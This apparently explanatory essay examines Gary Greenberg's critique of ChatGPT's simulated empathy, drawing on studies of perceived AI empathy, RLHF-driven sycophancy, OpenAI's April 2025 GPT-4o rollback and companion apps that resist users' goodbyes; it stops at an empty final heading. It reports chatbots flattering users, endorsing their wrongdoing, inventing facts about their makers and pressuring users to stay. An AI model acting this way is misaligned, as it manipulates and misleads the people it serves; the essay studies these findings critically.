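# Gary Greenberg on chatbot empathy, engagement design and human attachment to AI

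## Greenberg's argument and where it comes from

Gary Greenberg is an American psychotherapist and writer who practises in Connecticut and has spent much of his writing career criticising how psychiatry defines mental illness. In "Putting ChatGPT on the Couch", an essay for The New Yorker, he described conversations in which he played the therapist and gave ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, the role of patient. He argues that a chatbot's language of understanding and concern draws people into a relationship in which only they have anything at stake, and that the companies that make chatbots benefit from it. This account of the essay relies on a report in the technology magazine Digit, not on Greenberg's own text.

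### A critic of diagnosis

Greenberg took his first degree at Swarthmore College in 1979, a master's at Southern Connecticut State University in 1983 and a doctorate at Saybrook University in 1992, according to The Sun, an American magazine that ran a long interview with him. The magazine dates the opening of his first practice, in New London, Connecticut, to 1984, but Greenberg says in the interview that it was 1983. Wikipedia's entry on him mixes in the life of a comparative psychologist with the same name. On his website, Greenberg lists four books, work for magazines including Harper's and Mother Jones, and the Erik Erikson Award for mental health reporting.

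Greenberg got into print through his correspondence with Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber. Kaczynski's lawyers wanted a diagnosis of schizophrenia because it made an execution less likely. Greenberg thought the diagnosis was false. He also thought it did harm, because once Kaczynski was considered sick, nobody had to answer the questions about technology in his manifesto.

*Manufacturing Depression* grew out of something Greenberg noticed in his own office. Around 1990, clients began arriving with a diagnosis of depression and a prescription for Prozac. He has no objection to people taking drugs to feel better, he told The Sun, but it troubled him that they had to have an illness to get the drug, because people who believe they have an illness come to see themselves differently. He explains the drug industry's need for the illness by pointing to American ideas of self-reliance. In his account,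 Americans are expected to find happiness by their own efforts and look down on anyone who gets it from a pill, but the sick may rely on outside help without guilt. A company selling a mood-changing drug therefore does best if its customers believe that their malaise is a chemical fault, much like diabetes.

When Deb Kory, interviewing Greenberg for the website Psychotherapy.net, suggested that drug companies had looked for an illness to fit their product, he answered that it was "not quite that conspiratorial". He said several factors had combined to benefit some patients, many doctors and, above all, the industry. He was most critical of the advertising. Companies began to advertise antidepressants to consumers in the late 1990s. By then, he says, scientists already knew that the serotonin-deficiency theory of depression was wrong, but the advertisements gave no indication of this.

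In 2007 Greenberg himself applied to join a trial for minor depression. The researchers told him that he had major depression, and he ended up in a trial of omega-3 fatty acids instead. He had gone in suspecting that such trials were at best troubled and at worst rigged, but the diagnosis still affected him. He began to feel better, and to wonder whether he had the disease after all. A laboratory later told him that his capsules were placebos.

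*The Book of Woe* follows the revision of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which American psychiatry uses to name and define disorders. Greenberg holds that its categories are constructs, groupings of symptoms that nobody can yet tie to a biological cause. The manual lists nine symptoms of major depression and requires five for a diagnosis, so two patients with the diagnosis may have only one symptom in common. He told Kory that the psychiatrists who write the manual understand this perfectly well and would rather other people didn't. He also told The Sun that every disease creates a market, and counted himself among the people who profit.

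The psychiatrist Jeffrey Lieberman has called Greenberg's books "anti-psychiatrist screeds", but the description fits badly. Greenberg sometimes suggests that a client see a doctor about medication, and he told Kory that he very much hoped the drugs would work for a psychotic patient in hospital. His narrower complaint about the antidepressant trade is that companies sell something that makes people feel better along with a story about what is wrong with them. The story serves the companies' interests and changes how buyers understand themselves, which can happen without anyone planning the whole thing. In the ChatGPT essay, he seems to make the same complaint about a new product, with expressions of empathy taking the place of the chemical imbalance.

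### How a chatbot can play a patient

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that stores patterns from an enormous quantity of text as numbers. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains that the model builds its reply one word at a time by predicting a likely next word. "Instead of turning left, she turned" could continue with "right", "around" or "back", and because the choice involves some randomness, the same question can get different answers. To predict text well, a model has to learn more than grammar, including how the people in a story or a quarrel on a web forum would talk. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that models therefore learn to simulate many characters, and that a later stage of training, in which developers reinforce the answers they prefer, selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant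 that users normally meet. They offer this as a useful way of thinking and are unsure how complete it is. If it is roughly right, a patient is another character the model can simulate, because it has learned from plenty of text in which people describe their anxieties and childhoods.

Models can also slip out of the Assistant character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) prompted Gemma, Qwen and Llama, three models whose internals outsiders can inspect, to play up to 275 roles and recorded their internal activity. That activity varied mainly along a line from consultants and evaluators at one end to ghosts, bards and tricksters at the other, with the default Assistant close to the consultants' end. Coding and how-to questions kept the models there, while emotional disclosures and requests to reflect on their own workings pushed them away. A therapist who asks a chatbot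 about its inner life is asking for that kind of reflection. The study did not test ChatGPT, so the finding is only suggestive for it.

*When AI Takes the Couch* (Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT in something closer to a controlled version of Greenberg's set-up. It addressed ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as therapy clients and asked them questions from a list that therapists use with people. None of the questions described training as traumatic or punishing, yet the models told coherent life stories in which early training was a chaotic childhood and later training was punishment. ChatGPT was more guarded than the other two, but its replies still dwelt on shame and the strain of having to refuse people. Anthropic's Claude repeatedly declined the role of client.

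The therapist's manner strongly affected how anxious the models appeared. On a standard seven-item anxiety questionnaire, they scored in the range considered moderate or severe for humans in 80% of sessions with a warm therapist and 96% with a cognitive-therapy style. They never scored that high with neutral or boundary-setting therapists. The therapy setting did not produce all of the content, though, because the same themes of training and constraint came up when the researchers replaced therapy with a performance review. Khadangi and colleagues do not claim that the models are conscious or suffer. They do show that chatbots ordinarily describe a troubled past when a sympathetic questioner invites them to, so Greenberg's patient was not unusual.

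### The conversations with Casper

Greenberg called his chatbot patient Casper. He had already told The Sun that he no longer wrote about his human clients, because telling their stories breaks their trust, and disguising them well enough to protect them turns the story into fiction. Writing about a chatbot avoids that difficulty.

One exchange that Digit reports was about the unconscious. In psychoanalysis, this is the part of mental life that influences people without their being able to explain it, which is why an analyst does not treat a patient's explanation of himself as final. The idea applies only partly to a chatbot. The text the model learned from and the adjustments OpenAI made afterwards shape Casper's replies in ways that Casper, the character, cannot report. But Freud's unconscious contains wishes, and nothing in the account of word-by-word prediction requires the program to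 have any. If wishes do influence the replies, the obvious place to look for them is among the people who built the system.

The most striking part of the conversations is a set of three wishes that ChatGPT, writing as Casper, attributed to its makers. The model generated these wishes in a therapy scene, and nobody at OpenAI stated them.

An earlier chatbot also supplied information about its makers on request. In *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!*, Roine, Refsum and Rettberg (2026) reread the two-hour conversation that the journalist Kevin Roose had with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Roose asked who had trained it, and it named Alice, Bob and Carol, the stock names of textbook examples. When he asked for surnames, it gave Smith, Jones and Lee, with an anecdote about each. He then asked whether these were their real names. Bing said no, the trainers were hiding their identities,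 and asked whether that was fair. Each question assumed that the chatbot knew something, and each reply filled in what the question had assumed. Roine and colleagues add that such replies draw on familiar story templates. Casper's three wishes also fit a very familiar template, and they may have no better source than Alice, Bob and Carol, however shrewd they sound.

Greenberg also admits that the conversations with Casper drew him in, and he treats his absorption as a finding. He can report on this part of the experiment better than anyone else, and his profession gives him a reason to take it seriously. Analysts since Freud have watched their own reactions to patients, which they call countertransference, and Greenberg told The Sun that psychiatry lost a safeguard when it moved away from this practice.

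It is less clear what the finding is about. The first well-known chatbot, Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA of the 1960s, imitated a therapist by repeating users' words back to them, and people responded as though to a person. Roine and colleagues quote the media scholar Janet Murray's explanation that the therapy scene gave both the machine and the user a script, with the user playing the client. Greenberg reversed the roles and played the therapist. That role calls for close, patient attention to whatever the other party says, and it has been his job since the early 1980s. Some of the pull he felt may have come from choosing that role. A person asking ChatGPT for a recipe would not have been in the same position, although a lonely person asking it for company might be.

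### The argument in five premises

The division into steps is a reconstruction, because Greenberg wrote an essay rather than a proof. Each premise has a note below it identifying whose statement it is.

1. The chatbot performs empathy without feeling it. This is Greenberg's position, as Digit reports it.
2. The performance is designed to win the user's trust. The conclusion is Greenberg's. Within the conversations, the statements about what the makers want are Casper's.
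3. It draws in even a wary user. This is Greenberg's testimony about himself.
4. The resulting bond is one-sided. This is Greenberg's judgement: the user can be moved, comforted or hurt, and the chatbot has nothing to lose.
5. The makers gain while the user bears a hidden cost. That the relationship serves the makers is Greenberg's contention. The tidy balance of gain against hidden cost is safest read as Digit's interpretation of him.

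Some of these claims could be wrong without undermining the others. The claim about design is the most vulnerable, because it concerns what people at a company intended, and Casper's statements are poor evidence of that. Greenberg could drop it and keep most of the rest. His account of antidepressants didn't depend on a plot, and a similar account of chatbots would need only that companies train their models towards replies people like, and that people like to feel understood. Someone would still profit from the result, even though nobody had planned it. But the accusation would be weaker, because it is more serious to accuse a company of building a chatbot to win people's trust than of having no reason to mind when it does.

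The claim about wary users is modest if read literally. One honest case is enough to show that wariness *can* fail, and Greenberg supplies one. Showing that it usually fails, or that most users form any bond at all, would take evidence about many people. Greenberg, a therapist writing an essay about his own reactions, is an unusual user.

Therapy, like a relationship with a chatbot, is one-sided, as Kory pointed out to Greenberg years before the essay. Clients pay and have strong feelings about the therapist, who decides how much to reveal. Greenberg does not tell clients about an argument with his son, and he described his work as "a performance", adding that he did not mean it cynically. His objection to Casper must therefore be the lack of reciprocity, since he would have to fault himself too if he objected to performance or imbalance. In a reciprocal relationship, each side can be affected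 by the other and has something at stake. A therapist who keeps quiet about his own life can still be worried or changed by a client.

Greenberg's earlier books are the best guide to what he is likely to mean by the cost. With antidepressants, he cared about how people's understanding of themselves changed once they accepted the story that came with the prescription, not about the price of the pills. The matching worry about chatbots would be about what people come to accept as being understood, more than about subscriptions or hours. Greenberg was always willing to let adults make that kind of bargain, so long as they took the drug, as he put it to The Sun, "with your eyes open". That rule is hard to apply to chatbots because, by his own account, he knew what Casper was and it still drew him in.

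## Simulated empathy and what a chatbot says about itself

Greenberg's first premise is that a chatbot performs empathy without feeling it. But "empathy" covers several abilities, and a chatbot doesn't lack them all in the same way. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) distinguish three kinds in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*. Cognitive empathy is recognising accurately what another person feels, emotional empathy is feeling some of it too, and motivational empathy is caring how the other person fares and wanting to help. People can have one kind without another. A good swindler, for example, has plenty of cognitive empathy but no motivational empathy.

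### One message, three replies

Suppose someone writes, "My father died and I feel nothing."

A friend may misread this. She may take it for coldness, or start crying and feel a grief that the sender doesn't. To share the sender's state, she would have to go numb. But most of what she offers is the wish to help. She may drop what she is doing and come over, and she may remember the date next year.

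A therapist will probably recognise numbness as a common reaction to a death, and will want to know more about the "nothing". He may feel little himself if this is his seventh client of the day. He also has a duty to do more than comfort the client. A psychologist interviewed in Scientific American's *Why ChatGPT Shouldn't Be Your Therapist* says a therapist's job is to validate clients and also to point out harmful patterns, which she fears a chatbot will simply reinforce.

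A chatbot can reply within seconds that numbness is common after a death and doesn't mean the sender didn't love him. This may recognize the sender's feelings as well as the therapist's reply does, and better than the friend's. Nobody has shown that the system shares any feeling, so the reply counts as simulated empathy, meaning language that expresses understanding and concern but comes from a system not known to feel either. Motivation is harder to judge. Training gives the model a strong tendency to write helpful replies, which looks much like wanting to help during the conversation. But it doesn't lead the model to wonder the following week how the funeral went. In Gresham College's *AI as Therapist?* (2026), the computer scientist Matt Jones distinguishes responsiveness from empathy, and responsiveness seems the right word for what the chatbot has.

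*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes a view that a chatbot's lack of feeling matters less than people think. On this view, the important thing is whether the recipient feels comforted and cared for, and a machine has some advantages because it is always available and doesn't tire of other people's troubles.

The psychoanalyst Todd Essig disagrees. In *Will Love for Learning Matter Anymore?*, a talk he gave at Harvard in November 2025, he argues that a therapist's care has practical effects. It lets patients discuss shameful things and makes the therapist's commitment believable to a patient who has stopped caring about her own welfare. One of his own cases complicates the argument. A socially isolated patient with a history of self-harm improved significantly over a year in which she turned to Claude all day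 for reassurance, and Essig gives the chatbot credit. She knows it is only a program. She was also seeing Essig throughout, so the case doesn't show how much of her improvement came from the chatbot and how much from a person who cared about her.

The assumption that a chatbot and a caring person would write the same words is most plausible for a single reply. Over months, someone who cares will act differently from someone who doesn't, and people read a kind message partly as a sign of what the sender will do later. So they could reasonably value the same words less when they come from a machine.

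### What a label changes

Psychologists have tested this by changing only who people believe wrote a reply. *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. In the first, 725 people described a recent emotional experience, then waited 60 seconds for a reply. Some believed an AI was writing it and others believed another participant was, but an AI wrote every reply. Those who believed a person had written theirs rated it as more empathic, a fairly small effect of about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.34).

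Across the nine studies, replies labelled as human also produced more positive feelings and fewer negative ones. The difference came mainly from replies that emphasised caring about the person and sharing their feelings. Participants also gave lower ratings to replies labelled as human when they suspected, without being prompted, that an AI had helped. Anat Perry, one of the researchers, warns in Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* that once people assume AI writes every message, messages from real people may stop seeming sincere.

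Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the first study as a class project at Stanford, with a newer model and 272 participants in the final analysis. The gap was somewhat larger (d = 0.47). It was statistically significant for sharing and caring but not for recognising the feeling. Replies labelled as AI scored lower but still averaged more than 8 out of 10 for empathy.

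Those studies used only AI replies. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, also varied who actually wrote the reply. They took 65 medical questions from an online forum, each with one answer from a physician and one from ChatGPT, and asked 1,454 people to imagine being the patient. Each participant read one answer, with a label that named its author correctly or incorrectly, and rated its empathy from 1 to 5.

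| Actual author | Participants believed a physician wrote it | Participants believed a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

Answers scored about 0.3 of a point higher when readers believed a human had written them, and about a full point higher when ChatGPT actually had. Answers correctly labeled as a chatbot's therefore easily outscored answers correctly labeled as a physician's. This is partly because the physicians were answering strangers on a forum, and coders who didn't know who had written each answer found the physicians' answers much more hurried.

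Festor and colleagues found a weaker label effect. Their participants read advice to a friend whose relationship might be ending, half of it written by people and half by GPT-4. In the first experiment, with 641 participants, the label made no significant difference to any rating, but the researchers had excluded nearly a third of the original sample for failing to recall their instructions. In the second experiment, with 500 participants, the label was repeated on every page. The AI label lowered ratings of overall quality and emotional empathy, while the drops for the other two kinds of empathy missed the researchers' strict threshold for significance. Whether the author was a person or an AI may have mattered more to Rubin's participants, because they had just described something that had happened to them, while Festor's participants were judging advice meant for someone else.

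The results conflict less than they first appear to. People readily accept that a machine can recognise a feeling, and they mark it down mostly for claiming to share one. They are drawing roughly the same distinction as Greenberg.

They also act on it, though only to a degree. Wenger and colleagues let participants choose between two decks of cards, one with replies from people and one with replies from ChatGPT, both truthfully labelled. In one situation, participants imagined arriving to visit a father, with much left unsaid, and finding that he had died in his sleep. In the first three studies, participants chose the human deck 57%, 58% and 62% of the time, but they rated the AI replies they chose as more empathic and as showing more effort. A fourth study, which used events from participants' own lives, also found a preference for human replies and higher ratings for AI ones. The AI's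 lead in empathy depended heavily on the quality of the human replies. It was 0.83 of a point on a seven-point scale in the second study, where undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies. It fell to 0.18 in the third, which used carefully selected human replies, some by trained crisis responders.

These findings only partly support Greenberg's argument. Knowing that a machine wrote the words protects people a little, but not enough to make the words seem cold. That makes it easier to believe his account of being drawn in by Casper even though he knew what it was. However, all of these experiments measured reactions to short written replies, and a high rating for one message does not show that people would form a relationship with a chatbot.

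### Greenberg on suffering and placebos

Two of Greenberg's earlier pieces show how he thought about care before he wrote about ChatGPT. Neither concerns chatbots.

In 2014 Greenberg reviewed Leslie Jamison's essay collection *The Empathy Exams* for The American Scholar, under the title *We, Not Me*. Jamison had worked as a medical actor, simulating illnesses so that trainee doctors could practise diagnosis and bedside manner. Greenberg thought her real subject was less empathy than the suffering that demands it. He praised the book for exploring suffering "and the claims it makes upon us", and warned that people who ignore or anaesthetise pain put their humanity at risk. In the review, he treats empathy as a response to a demand that one person's pain makes on another. A chatbot can produce suitable sentences without being under any such demand, so someone who holds this view could object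 to Casper even if every sentence were perfect. Casper's role also resembles Jamison's old job, since in both cases a simulated patient received a practitioner's real attention.

In the second piece, "What if the Placebo Effect Isn't a Trick?" (The New York Times Magazine, 2018), Greenberg wrote, by contrast, that a patient with irritable bowel syndrome will get better if a doctor gives her a sugar pill and tells her what it is, especially if the doctor is warm and attentive. He reported that Ted Kaptchuk and Kathryn Hall at Harvard had linked patients' responses to placebos with variants of a gene for an enzyme called COMT. Hall had come to think that the brain might translate "the act of caring into physical healing" through a chemical pathway.

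If an honestly labelled sugar pill can help, an honestly labelled chatbot might help too. Greenberg could reply that in his article a person hands over the pill, and that person's care is supposed to produce much of the benefit. But he would then need evidence that simulated care helps less.

The surgeon David Gorski attacked the article on the website Science-Based Medicine. His main objection is that placebos change what patients report more than they change the disease. In a 2011 asthma study, a placebo relieved patients' feeling of breathlessness nearly as well as a real drug but did not improve their lung function, and a false sense of security about asthma can be fatal. Gorski also argues that trials of openly labelled placebos still deceive patients by telling them how powerful placebos are. He finds the genetic evidence thin because one analysis covered 102 of a trial's 262 patients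 and showed a modest correlation. He also complains that Greenberg relied on Kaptchuk and Hall without quoting a sceptic. He does think medicine can learn from the relationship between doctor and patient without using fake treatments.

The asthma example is a warning about the empathy experiments, which also rely mainly on what people report. Someone who feels understood may or may not be coping better with a father's death. In *Perceived Support Is Not Psychological Change*, Mahat-Shamir, Payes and Kagan argue that even a real fall in symptoms among people who use chatbots for emotional support wouldn't show how it came about. They suggest that chatbots may work mainly by mirroring users and prompting them to reflect, without any meeting of two minds.

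### Casper as a witness

Casper's three wishes may not be inside information, even though they sound like a confession. A model that follows its user's lead may produce self-criticism for the same reason it produces praise, and Greenberg, a therapist with a long record of criticising an industry, was a natural audience for criticism of Casper's makers.

Khadangi and colleagues offer the best evidence on how much of this kind of talk comes from the questioner. Their therapist assured ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini that they were safe and could trust him. In later experiments totaling 525 sessions, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time. They scored the replies for eleven recurring themes, such as punishment, constraint and fear of replacement, without knowing which version of the conversation each reply came from.

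The models' anxiety scores were much higher with warm therapists than with neutral ones, although the models identified the questionnaire by name in every session. In a separate experiment, however, Gemini produced fewer of the themes with a warm interviewer.

The themes appeared in the models' first answers, before any story could build up. They became more frequent as a conversation went on, but starting a fresh chat for every question made little difference to the overall total. In one experiment, the researchers told the models that their training had not involved punishment and that their earlier account was wrong, but the themes did not detectably decline. When the researchers instead invited the models to correct misleading claims about feelings, nearly every answer included a disclaimer, but the models then went on describing their training and constraints.

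The meaning of these results is disputed. Khadangi and colleagues say that role-play alone cannot explain them, and infer a stable pattern in how the models describe themselves. *Can AI feel distress?* (The Week, 2026) quotes the Harvard psychiatrist John Torous on the study. He leaves open whether the outputs are intrinsic to the models, but says the study shows that chatbots have biases, which can shift with use and over time, and so are not neutral.

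The stories may simply reflect the text the models learned from. A chatbot asked about its past has little to describe except its training, and people who write about training use words like "reward", "penalty" and "constraint". Learning from similar text would explain why models from three companies had very similar profiles of themes. It would also explain why the stories are stable without making them reliable, since a model can repeat the same borrowed story in every session. The experiments can't rule this out, because even the version without a therapist, a performance review, asked the models about their strengths and limitations.

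Either way, Casper's statements are weak evidence about OpenAI's motives. Testimony supports a claim only if the witness would be less likely to give it if the claim were false. Suppose that ChatGPT, questioned by a sceptical therapist, would accuse its makers nine times out of ten whether they were guilty or innocent. The accusation should then change nobody's mind. The real figures are unknown, but one could get some idea of them by having a therapist who admires OpenAI question ChatGPT. If Casper then described its makers as selfless, the accusation would mostly reflect the questioner's views.

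A chatbot's statement can still be true, whatever produced it. In one of its answers to Khadangi and colleagues, Gemini described a "100 Billion Dollar Error" about the James Webb telescope as a memory that had changed its personality. Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, made a public mistake about the telescope in 2023, and the market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion. The error was real, but the claim of a personal memory is much more doubtful. Gemini describes both with the same confidence, so confirming the error requires checking news reports from the time. Casper may likewise be right about its makers, perhaps because the model learned from critics who were right. In that case, the support for its claims comes from the critics' evidence, and Casper's repetition adds no further support.

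Confirming a claim about motive would take records from the people who made the decisions. Design documents, or a company's instructions to the people who rate its model's replies, could show that a team chose a warmer manner to win trust. The best evidence that a company wants to keep people talking would be the measures it uses to decide whether to release a new version, especially if managers' pay depends on them. Showing that a company knew about harm and carried on would take the internal warnings and a record of what managers did after reading them. Documents that a court obtains deserve more weight than public statements, since a company has an interest in how it describes its motives. The same records could also clear a company, for instance by showing that it rejected a version because it was bad for users, even though it increased use.

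## Flattery, engagement and manipulation

The charge that chatbot warmth is manipulation combines three claims: that training rewards answers that please people, that companies optimise their chatbots to increase use, and that companies intend to exploit their users. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a company could train a flattering model by accident, or could want people to use its product every day because it believes the product is good for them. The public evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others, and the records that would settle what OpenAI's managers wanted are mostly not public.

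### How ratings turn into flattery

In preference training, raters typically compare two answers to the same prompt and choose one. A separate program, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give every answer a score, r. In the standard version, the chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

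Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. If raters choose a flattering answer over a candid one 60% of the time, the flattering answer's score must be higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

Developers then train the chatbot towards high-scoring answers while limiting how far it moves from the original model, a process usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out the consequences in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is how strongly training favours high scores, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model originally gives the flattering and the candid answer equally often, training with β = 1 makes it flatter 60% of the time, as often as the raters chose flattery. With β =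 5 it flatters 88% of the time, a much stronger tendency than the raters' mild preference, although nobody asked for flattery.

The effect also depends on how often the starting model flatters. If it did so only 1% of the time, the same push with β = 5 would raise that to about 7%.

Training on raters' preferences also doesn't always increase flattery when most raters prefer it. In a hypothetical case, raters compare ten flattering answers with the same candid one. They prefer nine of the flattering answers 60% of the time, but the tenth endorses something dangerous and wins only 1% of the time. Flattery wins 54% of the comparisons overall, yet its average score is slightly lower than the candid answer's because the tenth answer loses by so much. Very light training would therefore make flattery a little rarer. Heavier training would make it more common again, since the model would drop the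 tenth answer and favour the other nine.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favour agreement or correction when a user's question hints at a false belief. They generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The correcting answers usually scored higher on average, but the agreeing answers did so for roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers had a chatbot write several answers and kept the one with the highest score, the selected answers became more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the others. The reward models inside commercial chatbots may favour agreement more or less than the public ones.

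Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. They have not tested this, but it describes ChatGPT's thumbs-up button rather well, since users can rate answers that flatter them.

Deference also has sources other than preference training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of openly available models, from before any training as an assistant to the finished product. Even the versions without assistant training shifted towards a wrong answer if the prompt said that someone believed it, and a professor's opinion moved them more than an unreliable stranger's. They mostly kept their answers when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think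 that's right." Every version with assistant training gave up its answer after this reply more often than the model it came from.

In the Tülu 3 family of models, this caving was worst after the first stage of assistant training, in which a model imitates example answers, and preference training then reduced it. In the OLMo 2 family, it grew at every stage. These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, which is quite different from flattering a person about her marriage. Still, the results are evidence against blaming the problem entirely on raters who like to hear that they are right.

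### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI has described one case in which its own training went wrong. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. On Sunday 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

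OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a fuller account a few days later, it said the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, but it calls this an early assessment and doesn't say how much the ratings contributed.

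The release decision is at least as informative as the training error. Before launch, OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users and got good results from their ratings, their choices between paired answers and their "usage patterns". Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and it released the model because the users liked it. It later described this as "the wrong call".

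This is good evidence, though it comes from OpenAI's own account, that rewarding pleasing answers can produce flattery in a real product and that a company can mistake the flattery for quality. It also shows that OpenAI considered usage, among other things, before a release. It is poor evidence of a plan to exploit anyone. A company that wanted a flattering chatbot would have had less reason to withdraw a version its test users liked, although public embarrassment could also explain the withdrawal.

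### What agreement does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often chatbots side with their users and how this affects people. Across 11 models, chatbots endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than humans did. One set of 2,000 questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The researchers picked only cases in which the forum had ruled against the person asking, and the models took that person's side in 51% of them. In an example that The Decoder quotes, someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The top human reply explained that visitors were meant to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

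The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may have quite different rates. The findings about effects on people are likely to hold for longer, because those effects depend on what a chatbot says, whichever model it uses.

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a real conflict from their lives.

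| Experiment | Belief in being right (7-point scale) | Willingness to repair the relationship (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. After critical replies from the chatbot, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after replies that sided with them. They still trusted the approving chatbot more and rated its answers higher. In the live chat, they rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher than for the critical one.

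Writing the reply in a warm, human style made no significant difference to whether people thought they were right or wanted to make amends. They changed their minds because the chatbot agreed with them. Agreement in a flat, mechanical tone would apparently have done much the same damage, so Greenberg's argument, which starts from the chatbot's empathy, may concern the less harmful part of its behaviour. Another finding supports him. People who believed an AI had written the reply trusted it less than those who believed a person had, but it influenced them just as much. Greenberg says roughly the same of himself, that his scepticism didn't protect him.

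The comparison has a serious weakness, though, because no group talked to a neutral chatbot. In the preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that they told one chatbot in the live chat to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. Neither was told to weigh the case on its merits. The conflicts were deliberately ambiguous, so some participants may well have been in the right and been told they were wrong. The experiment shows that a chatbot's verdict moves people. But few people would be keen to return to a chatbot that scolded them, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap comes from flattery and how much from scolding.

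"Dependence" is also a strong word for the result. After a single session, participants said they would probably use the chatbot again for similar questions, but nobody checked whether they did.

### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Flattery might keep people coming back as a side effect of pleasing them. Some companion chatbots go further and object when the user tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play the user in 200 short conversations on each of six apps, ending each conversation with a message such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged whether each reply to that message put emotional pressure on the user to stay, such as by saying it was too soon to go or that the chatbot would suffer.

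| App | Replies that pressured the user to stay | Carries advertising |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

The average that De Freitas and colleagues report, 37.4%, leaves out Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and falls to 31% when Flourish is included. Flourish's rate was zero, which shows that a companion app can let people leave, and the researchers take this as a sign that the makers' aims matter. But it is one app, and the rates for the other five don't closely match how the companies earn their money. Chai, which carries advertising, had the lowest rate of the five.

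To find out whether the pressure works, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. When it wished them a calm and peaceful day, they stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. When it replied, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing," they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The paper reports up to 14 times more engagement, but the baseline was very low, and the extra time was less than a minute and a half. Guilt-inducing and possessive replies also worked, but less well. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply was as effective after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it did not depend on an established relationship.

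The reasons people stayed are more troubling than the time they lost. When the chatbot hinted at something unsaid, people stayed out of curiosity. Its other replies drew short bursts of annoyed messages. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed in either case. In about three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations the researchers read, the person said again that they wanted to leave. Many were simply being polite, like the participant who reassured a pleading chatbot, "You have been more than enough."

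In the last experiment, 1,137 participants read a single exchange and said how they would react. They were much more inclined to abandon the app and warn others about it when the chatbot pleaded or grabbed the user's arm. The "one more thing" reply, which had held people longest, provoked no more of these reactions than a neutral goodbye, which suggests that a company could use it with less risk of a backlash.

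The researchers excluded ChatGPT from the audit because its makers do not sell it as a companion. The audit also does not establish who is responsible for the replies or whether anyone intended them. De Freitas and colleagues say it is still unknown whether the behaviour comes from training, developers' instructions or an accidental combination of the two, and whether the designers know how common it is. On Character.ai, users create the characters, so a possessive boyfriend may be possessive because a user wrote him that way.

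### Hours, return visits and revenue

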